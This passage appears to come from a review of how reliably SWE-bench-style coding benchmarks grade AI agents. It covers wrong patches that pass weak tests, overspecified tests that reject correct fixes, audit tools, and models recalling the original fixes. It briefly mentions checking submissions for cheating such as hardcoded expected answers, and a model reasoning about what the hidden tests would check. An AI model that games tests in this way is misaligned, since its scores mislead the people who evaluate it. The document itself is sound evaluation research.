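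Human reviewers also make mistakes. A bug can be fixed correctly in a different file from the one the developer changed, so the 9 patches in that group are not necessarily wrong. One published example of an incorrect fix is also doubtful. The task was to make Django's `OrderedSet` work with Python's `reversed` function. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary that stores the set's elements, while the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, so the outputs differ. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, return the same elements in the same order.

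Reading patches also takes a lot of time, and someone has to repeat the work for every new agent. Later methods therefore use tests to find the suspicious patches.

### Comparing a patch with the reference

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for a test on which a submission and the gold patch behave differently.

1. It runs the developer's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It selects up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
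2. For each function, it shows GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It requests ten answers and gives the model two rounds to repair tests that fail with both.
3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 (29.6%) of the three agents' 877 passing patches. In one task from SymPy, the algebra library, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised an error about imaginary numbers when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. CodeStory's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. This removes the error but also lets users create points that do have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test creates such a point and checks for an error, which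 only the gold patch raises.

Other differences are harmless, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly wrong and 4 to be certainly correct. They could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%) because the intended behaviour was unclear from the issue. For example, one undecided patch lets users save a matplotlib figure to a file. The reloaded figure has a canvas, the object that draws it on the screen, with the gold patch but not with the agent's patch, and nothing in the issue settles which result is correct.

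Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something that had worked before, as the SymPy patch did. Agents more often changed too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from an extra change in the agent's patch, and in only 4 from a missing one.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. This counts only the patches they were sure were wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Better test generation cannot narrow this range, because the issues do not give enough information to decide whether those patches are correct.

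### Adding tests to the benchmark

PatchDiff examines one submission at a time. *UTBoost* instead uses GPT-4o to strengthen each task's test suite once, so that the stronger suite can be applied to every submission. The model reads the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository, finds where a new test belongs, and writes many versions of it. If the gold patch and a submission get different results on the new tests, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak.

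They found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Among patches that had passed the original tests, 170 of 599 (28.4%) failed the new tests on the 23 Lite tasks, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) failed them on the 26 Verified tasks. These percentages cover only the tasks known to have weak tests, so the shares for the whole benchmarks are much lower.

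*UTBoost* also found a fault in the harness, which reads test results from a text log. When a log entry ran over two lines, the harness could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. Correcting this changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in both subsets and exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. The 345 wrong patches that the paper reports come from both this correction and the added tests.

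*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, GPT-5, and puts more effort into each task. In the first stage, the model is given the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests. It then reviews its tests and loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program finds the lines of code that the gold patch affects, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

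The second stage adapts mutation testing. The model writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. The main model then adds tests that reject the wrong patches and loosens tests that reject patches equivalent to the gold patch.

The team applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. *UTBoost*'s tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The model's first drafts caught wrong patches on 190 tasks, so most of the gain came from asking it for more tests. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised this to 198 tasks, and using deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

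But the tests come from the gold patch, so they can require behaviour that is incidental to the fix. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with tests of this kind. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a parameter made of raw bytes. The gold patch fixes the crash and also shortens the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test requires the text to be no longer than 42 characters, a limit the issue never mentions.

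The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before they counted the 2,184 rejections. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches. They report a 10.6% error rate (53 of 500 tasks), but for many of the 500 tasks no patch failed the new tests. Of the 251 tasks on which the new tests rejected a patch, 45 (about 18%) had needed their tests corrected.

Some tests that survived the inspection are also debatable. One Django issue is a request to change how the framework passes a password to the PostgreSQL client. The gold patch first converts the password to text, and the new test uses a number as the password. Twenty-five patches that passed the original tests leave out the conversion and fail the new test. Yu, Cao and colleagues call the conversion a requirement because the function that starts the client accepts only text. But their summary of the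 issue covers only the change in how the password is passed and does not mention numeric passwords.

They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches, so these counts do not measure how many rejections were justified.

*SWE-ABS* found no sign that tests are better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger changes and lower scores. The new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 97 of 150 tasks. The 150 came only from tasks that some agent had passed, so the higher share does not prove that the tests in Pro are worse.

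### TestJack: an audit of each submission

TestJack, which Yao and colleagues built on their formal model, starts from the prompt instead of the gold patch. Unlike *SWE-ABS*, it also examines the submission before writing tests.

Two language-model agents do the work. The first, the audit agent, starts with a submission that has passed the benchmark's own tests.

1. It sets up three copies of the repository, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one without any patch. An official test that passes on the unpatched copy says nothing about whether the submission solved the task.
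2. It breaks the prompt into separate requirements. For each one, it notes whether the official tests check it and whether the submission seems to meet it.
3. It looks for likely mistakes in the submission. It measures which branches of the new code the official tests never run, plants small faults to see which ones the tests miss, and checks for signs of cheating, such as expected answers written directly into the code.
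4. For each suspected mistake, it writes a test of the behaviour that the prompt requires. The test must fail on the submission and pass on the reference.

A reviewer agent then compares each test with the prompt and rejects any that require something the prompt does not. TestJack *refutes* the submission if at least one approved test fails on it, and anyone can rerun that test.

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing submissions from five benchmarks. The submissions came from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

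| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Source of the official tests | Passing submissions | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Pull requests | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SkillsBench | 13 | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Code changes, with human review | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
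| All | 1,359 | | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) |

The overall rate of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the submissions and 80% of the refutations. Without it, the rate is 18.6%. The highest rate, for SWE-Marathon, comes from only two tasks. The benchmarks are also hard to compare because all submissions for the two SWE-bench sets came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while those for the other benchmarks came from a mixture of models.

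### A refuted submission

One of the refuted submissions is for Navidrome, a music server written in Go. The task, from SWE-bench Pro, is to track each album's image files so that users can choose among several covers. The prompt explicitly requires a new database column for the paths of these files. Adding a column requires a *migration*, a script that changes the layout of an existing database.

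GPT-5.6 Sol's submission finds the image files and adds a field for them to the program's description of an album, but it contains no migration to add the matching database column, so the program refers to a column that does not exist.

The benchmark grades this task with a single test, which scans a folder and checks that the result lists `cover.jpg`. The scan does not use the database, so the submission passes. The official evaluation ran only 6.7% of the lines the submission added.

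TestJack's test creates a temporary database, runs Navidrome's migrations on it and checks whether the new column exists. The column exists with the reference solution but not with the submission. Navidrome's existing tests for storing albums also fail on the submission, with the message "no such column: image_files". The benchmark does not run those tests, which is the same gap that Wang and colleagues found in SWE-bench Verified.

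This refutation is very strong, since the prompt states the requirement and tests by Navidrome's own developers confirm the failure. A case from Open Library, an online book catalogue, is less clear. The task is to move users' notes from one book record to another when some of the notes conflict with existing ones. The function must report how many notes it could not move, but the submission reports one failure whenever there is a conflict. One of TestJack's tests has several conflicts and requires the function to count them. But the prompt describes its example as recording "one failure", and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this wording can be read differently. They base their verdict mainly on two other tests, which check that notes without a conflict still move and that conflicting notes survive.

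### How far to trust the refutations

Most refutations have had less scrutiny than these two. Yao and colleagues describe several cases in detail but do not report that anyone checked a random sample by hand, so the error rate of the two agents is unknown. When Wang and colleagues compared patches by hand, they could not reach a verdict on two thirds of the cases. TestJack's cases should be easier to judge, because each test starts from a requirement in the prompt, but a language model may also give a verdict where a careful person would hesitate.

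A test can reject a valid patch even if it passes on the reference solution. When the prompt allows two readings, the reference follows one of them, and a test that requires that reading will pass on the reference. One example is a DeepSWE task for Textual, a Python library for text-based interfaces. The prompt asks for a flag that shows whether a log window is following its newest entries, but it does not define the flag for windows with automatic scrolling turned off. For an empty window of this kind, the reference sets the flag to false, while all 30 audited submissions set it to true. TestJack produced a test that requires the flag to be false in this case.

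TestJack did not count the submissions as wrong in this case because, under its rule, the prompt is at fault if most models skip an unstated requirement. If only a minority of the models had chosen the other reading, their submissions would have counted as wrong. The rule also requires several models to compare, which the two SWE-bench sets did not provide.

TestJack also misses any mistake that a submission shares with the reference. Its assumption that the official tests never require more than the prompt matters little for individual refutations but affects the totals. Yao and colleagues' "corrected rate" subtracts refuted submissions but does not add back correct ones that failed unfair tests, so the method can only lower a score.

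The most useful check on TestJack comes from a version that runs fewer audits. An agent writes extra tests for each task without seeing any submission. TestJack then audits up to three randomly chosen submissions per task and runs the tests from those audits on all the others. One DeepSWE task asks for a new way to store cookies in the web library httpx, and the new store must work wherever the library accepts cookies. The official tests use it only when they create a client, not for single requests, and 42 submissions passed them. A test for single requests caught nine of these submissions. Together, the extra tests and the three audits refuted 24 of the 42.

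On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, the cheaper version refuted 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But it refuted 1,863 submissions in total, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and only 49.2% of the 1,863 were also refuted by the full audit.

Whichever version is right, the submissions they refute overlap only a little more than they would by chance. Of the 2,931 passing submissions in the three benchmarks, the full audit refuted 43% and the cheaper version 64%. Both refuted about 916 of the same submissions, compared with the roughly 804 expected if their verdicts were independent.

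Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts. A questionable test causes more errors in the version that reuses tests, because TestJack applies it to every submission for the task without reviewing each new failure. The full audit could also have missed real mistakes, and so understated the share of wrong submissions, because it makes at most three attempts to write and confirm tests for each submission. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the submissions on which the two versions disagree.

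### DeepSWE: tests written from scratch

DeepSWE was designed to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. It has 113 new tasks for 91 existing repositories in five programming languages. Each task has a new prompt, a new reference solution and handwritten tests meant to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. Even so, TestJack refuted 43.5% of the passing submissions on DeepSWE, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

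One of the wrong patches that passed the official tests was for a task that adds a way to assign values to every second or third element of an array, or to its elements in reverse order. With this feature, `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the array `a`. The patch copies the elements one at a time within the same array. With [1, 2, 3], it first copies the 1 into the last place, which overwrites the 3 and gives [1, 2, 1]. It then can't copy the 3 into the first place, so the result stays [1, 2, 1] instead of becoming [3, 2, 1]. The official tests only assign values from a separate array, where this cannot happen.

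The size of the tasks may explain much of the high rate. Suppose a prompt has 40 requirements, the tests check 35 of them, and a submission has a 10% chance of missing each of the other five. About 41% of the submissions that pass would then be wrong, even though the tests cover nearly 90% of the requirements. For a small bug fix with one unchecked requirement, the share would be 10%. A benchmark with much larger tasks can therefore have better tests than a typical pull request and still accept more wrong submissions.

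Unclear prompts may also explain some of the refutations. By TestJack's own rule, 29 of the 113 prompts are underspecified, including the one for Textual. The audit used version 1.0 of DeepSWE from June 2026, so it does not reflect any later repairs.

Yao and colleagues also ran *SWE-ABS* on the same 2,848 passing submissions. Its tests rejected 8.6% of them, while the full TestJack audit refuted 43.5% and the cheaper version 64.0%. Part of the gap arises because *SWE-ABS* writes its tests before receiving any submission, so they can't cover every mistake. The extra tests that TestJack writes from the prompt alone, also before any submission, refuted only 12.1%.

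## Correct patches that fail because tests ask for more than the problem states

A test that a developer wrote to confirm one fix can reject correct patches as well as accept wrong ones. It may call a new function by the name the developer gave it, or compare an error message word for word. When a benchmark runs the same test on patches from solvers who have read only the issue, those patches must match every name, message or return value the test checks, even if the issue doesn't specify it.

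Pull requests also often include changes that the issue doesn't describe. A developer may close several issues at once, or work out the details with the reporter in the comments. The tests cover the whole change, while the prompt contains only the original text of one issue.

### Three tasks from SWE-bench Verified

Pyreverse, a program that comes with the Python code checker Pylint, draws diagrams of classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a variable should have. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The developer's fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. Nothing in the issue calls for a function of that name, but without it Python cannot load the test file, so every test in the file fails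 even if the patch produces the right diagram. OpenAI, which describes the case, says that many valid solutions fail this way. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks with missing names when they built SWE-bench, but they evidently missed this one.

In sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` should find the whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is always a solution, but the function left it out. The issue describes only this bug. The pull request also closed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime, and the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often added the missing zero but failed the tests for the two issues they had not been given.

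The third task, django-16667, concerns `SelectDateWidget`, a web form element for entering a year, month and day. Submitting a very large year made it crash with an OverflowError, and the issue is a request to fix the crash. The evaluation test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0" in this case. Aggarwal and Hu point out that the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A patch that does the same for very large numbers stops the crash and follows the existing convention, but it fails the test.

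OpenAI calls tests *narrow* if they enforce details of one implementation, as in the pylint task, and *wide* if they check functionality that the prompt does not describe, as in the SymPy task. The Django test is narrow because it requires the string "0-0-0". A benchmark maker can often loosen the overly specific check in a narrow test and keep the rest. With a wide test, the maker usually has to either delete the extra checks or add the missing requirements to the prompt.

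### The screening behind SWE-bench Verified

Soon after SWE-bench appeared, the developers of Agentless, a system for solving its tasks, inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), they found that 10% of the issues lacked information a solver needed, such as a required name or an exact string.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers (93, according to Wang and colleagues) review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three engineers independently rated each task on several criteria, including whether the prompt was clear enough and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks without major problems and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

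Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, give some idea of how much the screening helped. They examined the issue, the pull request and the discussions around both for every task in SWE-bench Verified and in two benchmarks whose makers had not rewritten the prompts by hand. The issue and pull request did not match in 13.6% of the tasks in Verified, compared with 24.3% in SWE-bench Multilingual and 44.3% in SWE-Gym. The table gives the share of tasks with each kind of mismatch, and a task can have more than one.

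| Mismatch | SWE-Gym | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require an exact text or number that is not in the issue | 15.9% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| The pull request does more than the issue asks | 17.6% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Later discussion added to or changed the request | 14.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| The pull request itself was faulty or incomplete | 6.2% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
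| The pull request completes an earlier one | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The first three kinds are rarest in Verified, and a careful reader of the task might notice them. Faulty pull requests are about as common in Verified as in the other two benchmarks. To discover the fault, a reviewer would usually have to look for a later pull request that reveals it. The three benchmarks draw on different projects, so the screening may not explain all of the difference.

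The 0.2% in the first row represents a single task, astropy-13033. According to its issue, the error should tell the user which columns are missing, but the test requires one particular sentence. The string "0-0-0" in django-16667 seems to fit the same definition, so the count is probably too low.

Reading thousands of tasks this way is slow, so Wang, Xu and He also built a tool to automate it. Three language-model agents each look for particular kinds of mismatch in the written record. A fourth agent compares their findings, and a fifth checks them against the code and can reject reported mismatches but not add new ones. With its best model, the tool's verdicts matched the human ones on 92% of SWE-Gym tasks.

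### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

SWE-bench Verified had 34 tasks that none of 131 agents on its leaderboard had resolved. Wang, Xu and He found a mismatch between the problem statement and the tests in 14 of them (41%), but in only 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had resolved. Unfair tests are more common among the tasks that look hardest, and rankings depend on those tasks once models can solve the rest.

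OpenAI audited this part of the benchmark and published the results in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were narrow in 49 of these and wide in 26, and the remaining 7 had other faults. This rate is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of a benchmark that engineers had already screened once.

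### Models that remembered the fix

A solver who already knows the original fix can pass an overspecified test without guessing. The projects in SWE-bench and their release notes are public, so a language model's training data may well include both.

OpenAI first saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In django-14725, for example, the tests use a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and that the hidden tests would probably check the new behaviour.

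To find out whether other models had similar knowledge, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the prompt, tests and gold patch of each task and had it question three models over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and for the strongest cases a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the solution away.

All three models could recall details of at least some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for django-11451, including the exact new condition, when given a short piece of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the issue and the patch for django-11099 when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it from astropy-13236. This last example is the weakest, because the fix consists of deleting those lines, which were already in Astropy's public code, so a model could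 reproduce them without having been trained on the pull request.

OpenAI gives examples of tasks each model knew but doesn't count them, so it is hard to say how much of a score comes from memory. Memory matters most on overspecified tasks, where a solver that doesn't already know the task can pass only by luck. Readers can't tell from the total score how much unfair tests lowered it or remembered fixes raised it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

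### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. SWE-bench Pro has fuller prompts, but its tests also come from the history of existing projects. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

An automatic filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, agents based on Codex, its coding system, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the repository for conventions that might settle a detail the prompt leaves open. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own views before seeing the filter's analysis.

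The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers' review found 249 (34.1%). These totals include tasks for which weak tests were the problem named most often, which make up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. Without them, the totals are about 23% and 25%. The two reviews therefore roughly agree on how many tasks are unfair to a good solver, and most of the difference between their totals comes from weak tests. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both totals miss any faults there.

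In one broken task, the solver has to convert a table of contents to Markdown. The prompt describes the spacing down to the character, and its example has one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. Because the prompt contradicts the tests rather than just omitting a detail, a submission that follows it exactly fails.

OpenAI also renamed its categories between the two audits. Narrow tests became "overly strict tests", and wide tests became "underspecified prompts". A mismatch like the one in the SymPy task therefore counted as a fault of the tests in February and of the prompt in July. Either description is reasonable, but the change matters when comparing the two audits category by category.

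### Asking two models whether a correct fix could fail

Audits like these take experts many hours and must be repeated for every new benchmark. In their study of what they call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap, Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overspecified tests using only language models. They asked two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and know the prompt but not the tests or the original fix. The judges had to decide whether, if each developer wrote a correct fix, all the fixes would pass the evaluation tests.

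The judges answer with a score:

1. The tests check what the prompt describes.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error.
3. The tests insist on one of several valid choices that a user could observe, such as an exact message or a particular order.
4. The tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix, for example on a private function or a new name.

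A test is unfair only if it rejects a fix that a competent developer might plausibly write, not a contrived one. A task counts as overspecified if both judges give it a 3 or 4. A test that requires a name the problem doesn't mention, such as `get_annotation`, deserves a 4. The judges read the prompt and the tests but not the gold patch, because it might bias them towards one solution. They don't see the repository either, so they can miss an existing convention that settles a detail.

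Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on tasks already known to be overspecified or fair. The overspecified examples were 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified, where all three reviewers had said that the tests might reject valid fixes, and 75 tasks from Pro whose tests another team had later repaired. The fair examples were 157 tasks from Verified to which no reviewer had objected. At least 90% of the top 30 submissions had resolved each of these, with patches that differed from one another. Aggarwal and Hu used 138 of the 344 tasks to develop the judges' instructions and kept the other 206 for the final test.

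In the final test, the judges flagged 100 of 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of 94 fair ones (4%). They did better on the tasks left out of Verified (97%) than on those from Pro (78%), whose prompts spell out more names and messages. Claude alone had exactly the same rates, so the second judge was unnecessary. GPT alone flagged 18% of the fair tasks.

Even the four false alarms are debatable. In each, both judges had found a choice that the tests require but the prompt leaves open, such as the order of a list without duplicates. Such a test is overspecified by the wording of the question, but it rarely makes agents fail, since nearly all the top agents made the required choice anyway.

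The main weakness of the validation is that it uses tasks on which three reviewers agreed, which are easier to judge than tasks on which they would differ. Aggarwal and Hu did not measure accuracy on borderline tasks. They also had no tasks from Pro that were known to be fair, so the false alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

### How many tasks the judges flagged

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in Pro (35%). Of the flagged tasks, 39 in Verified and 115 in Pro had a score of 4. All the judging, including the validation, cost $94.

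Misses and false alarms nearly cancel out for Verified. If the error rates from the final test held for the whole benchmark, the true share would be between 22% and 23%. For Pro, the same calculation with the lower detection rate of 78% gives about 42%, but it uses the false alarm rate from Verified.

A few of these tasks would have been hard to spot without knowing the project well. In django-13794, the issue describes a template filter that returns an empty string when it should join a piece of text to a "lazy" string. Django does not compute a lazy string until it is needed. Another test requires that two lazy *numbers* can be added with a plus sign, so a developer who repairs only the filter passes the filter's tests but fails this one.

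The judges flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had expected to take less than 15 minutes, and 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. This makes sense, because a longer fix involves more choices that a test can restrict. On average, the top 30 agent submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Difficulty explains only part of this gap, since it is still 52 points among the tasks expected to take less than 15 minutes.

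### Loosening the tests and grading again

The judges might still have flagged tasks that agents fail for some other reason. Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the tests for those tasks and checked whether patches that had failed would now pass.

1. They collected patches by the top 30 submissions that had failed an evaluation test but no regression test. There were 2,186 of these, for 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.
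2. They had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the tests to accept other reasonable fixes and keep every requirement that the prompt supports. It had the prompt, the gold patch and the judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. It could decline if it disagreed with the judges.
3. They accepted the edited tests only if the unrepaired code still failed, the gold patch passed, and patches that had passed the original tests still passed.
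4. They ran the failed patches on the edited tests.

Claude declined to edit 15 tasks and produced acceptable tests for the other 93. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Some of the original failures had been trivial. In django-11790, a form field should again give the browser the maximum length of a username. The original test requires the stored limit to be the number 255, but many patches stored the text "255", which produces the same HTML. The loosened test checks the HTML, and 22 of 23 patches passed it. In pylint-4661, pylint should follow a standard for where programs keep their files, and the issue names the folder `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a different folder, the one for cached data. None of the top 30 submissions had resolved this task, but all 30 patches passed the loosened test.

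### Why a pass on loosened tests proves little by itself

A loosened test may let wrong patches through, even if the original test was fair. To see how often this happens, Aggarwal and Hu applied the method to 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told Claude that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. In this *forced control*, 120 of 417 patches that had failed the original tests (29%) passed the loosened ones.

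Most of the 120 patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read two to four patches from each. In four of the five tasks, the patches they read fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related case that the deleted requirement had covered, so the original tests were right to reject them. On the remaining 74 tasks, only 8% of the patches that had failed the original tests passed after the requirements were deleted.

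In another comparison, Claude received no explanations from the judges and could leave the tests alone.

| Instructions to Claude | Failed patches that pass, flagged tasks | Failed patches that pass, tasks neither judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the tests, with the judges' explanations | 61% | not tried |
| Loosen the tests if necessary, without explanations | 49% | 0% |
| Loosen one requirement in any case | not tried | 29% |

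The 0% is weaker evidence than it appears, because Claude, which declined to change any of the 79 tasks, was also one of the judges that had found their tests fair, so it was partly repeating its own verdict. The 29% does not have this problem. The difference between 61% and 29% is too large to be chance (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 14 to 50 points), and it is good evidence that the flagged tests reject correct patches much more often than other tests do.

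The 1,331 patches are not necessarily all correct, and subtracting 29% from 61% doesn't give the share that are. The checks in step 3 guarantee that the edited tests reject the unrepaired code, but not that they reject a bad repair. The loosened test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any full path that contains pylint's name, so a patch that kept the data in `/tmp/pylint` would pass, although nothing in the issue supports using that folder. People have read only a handful of the patches. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the effect on scores as an upper bound. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. The forced control would give them only 2 to 6.

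A repair is more convincing when the loosened test still checks the full stated requirement. In one task from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, the program must preserve a description stored as binary data. The original tests also required the reference solution's way of converting the data to a standard form, which the prompt did not mention. *Longtail-SWE* removed that condition but still required the description to be preserved exactly. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 then passed unchanged.

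### Finding hidden names without a judge

A program can check whether a test uses a name that is missing from the prompt, although whether a return value is "reasonable" is a matter of judgement. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built such a check for five programming languages. It uses *static analysis*, examining the code without running it. For each test, it lists the names, file paths and fixed values that the test depends on, and classifies them by whether a solver could have known them. On data kept aside for evaluation, 89.2% of its findings were right, and it found 92.9% of the true cases.

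Ding applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the description does not state and a solver could not infer. Many languages compile a group of files together, so a single missing name stops the whole group from compiling. Groups with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable groups without one failed in 48.4%.

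Ding also tested the effect directly by removing one hidden name at a time from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests for that part of the code no longer compiled, so they failed before checking the behavior of the rest of the solution, which was still in place. This experiment avoids the difficulty with loosened tests because nobody has to decide whether an agent's patch is correct.

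Results from four more benchmarks suggest that the problem depends on how people build the tasks. Hidden requirements affected a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks that use release notes or language-model summaries as descriptions, but almost none in benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them together with their tests.

That last finding seems to conflict with the 23% of tasks flagged in the carefully screened SWE-bench Verified, probably partly because Aggarwal and Hu use a broader definition. Two thirds of the tasks they flagged in Verified have a score of 3, for tests that accept only one of several valid results, and most disputes of that kind do not involve a hidden name or path. A reviewer who compares a test with its prompt can more easily see that the test imports an unknown function than that "0-0-0" is only one of several sensible answers.

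### Why one ranking moved and the other held

The two studies also seem to disagree about rankings. Aggarwal and Hu report that 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places, if every newly passing patch counted. Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone and found that the leaderboard's order was robust.

Ding removes faulty tests from every run, including the runs that had passed them. Aggarwal and Hu keep the tasks and give each submission credit for its own patches, some of which may be wrong. Because the credits are uneven, a submission that used GPT-5.2 would gain 60 tasks and rise from 23rd to 14th, while another would gain 33 and fall from 14th to 24th.

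Scores at the top of the Verified leaderboard are also close. The first eight submissions are within 14 tasks of each other, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) questions whether their ranking is meaningful even if the tasks are sound. The top 30 are within 43 tasks, from 396 resolved down to 353. When gains differ by as much as 27 tasks, few submissions can keep the same rank.

The number of submissions that change rank is also a very sensitive measure, because two neighbouring submissions that swap places both count. A rank correlation compares the two orders as a whole, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the old and new rankings, calculated from Aggarwal and Hu's published scores, is about 0.87. Most submissions move, but strong ones mostly stay near the top and weak ones near the bottom, which is fairly close to what Ding found.

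Wang, Xu and He used the same benchmark as Aggarwal and Hu but removed the 68 mismatched tasks, much as Ding removed faulty tests. Pass rates rose by an average of 2.8 points, and 84 of 131 agents changed rank, mostly by one or two places and none by more than five. But nine of the top ten positions changed, so a buyer choosing between two leading agents could pick a different one depending on which tasks the benchmark includes.

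Although the runs keep their order in Ding's result, the hidden names change scores within individual repositories and favour agents that reproduce the original developers' names. An agent gets the same test result whether it reproduces those names because it has learned the project's naming conventions, which is a useful skill, or because it remembers the code.

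## Adding the missing requirements to the problem statement

When a test requires more than the prompt states, a benchmark maker can loosen the test or add the missing requirement to the prompt. Loosening the test may allow wrong patches to pass. Extending the prompt changes which programs count as correct, but the same programs pass as before because the tests are unchanged. For example, the test that expects an IndexError on [9, 9] would be fair if the prompt included "raise an IndexError if the list has fewer than two distinct values", and a submission that returned `None` would then be wrong.

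The drawback is that the missing information usually comes from the reference solution or its tests, and may contain part of the answer. The sentence about the IndexError reveals little of the solution. An instruction to remove repeats with `set`, sort the rest and take the second-to-last element would also remove the ambiguity, but it would give the solver the whole solution.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

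A benchmark has to hide some tests, because a solver who could see them all could write a program that fits only those tests. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about teams of coding agents, argues that a benchmark may hide individual tests but not requirements. If the prompt asks for a program that handles all valid JSON, a hidden test can fairly use a JSON file that the solver has never seen. But a hidden test can't fairly use a YAML file when the prompt asks for JSON and CSV support, because YAML support would be an unstated requirement. Likewise, if the prompt asks for an error log without specifying its wording, a test should not require one exact sentence.

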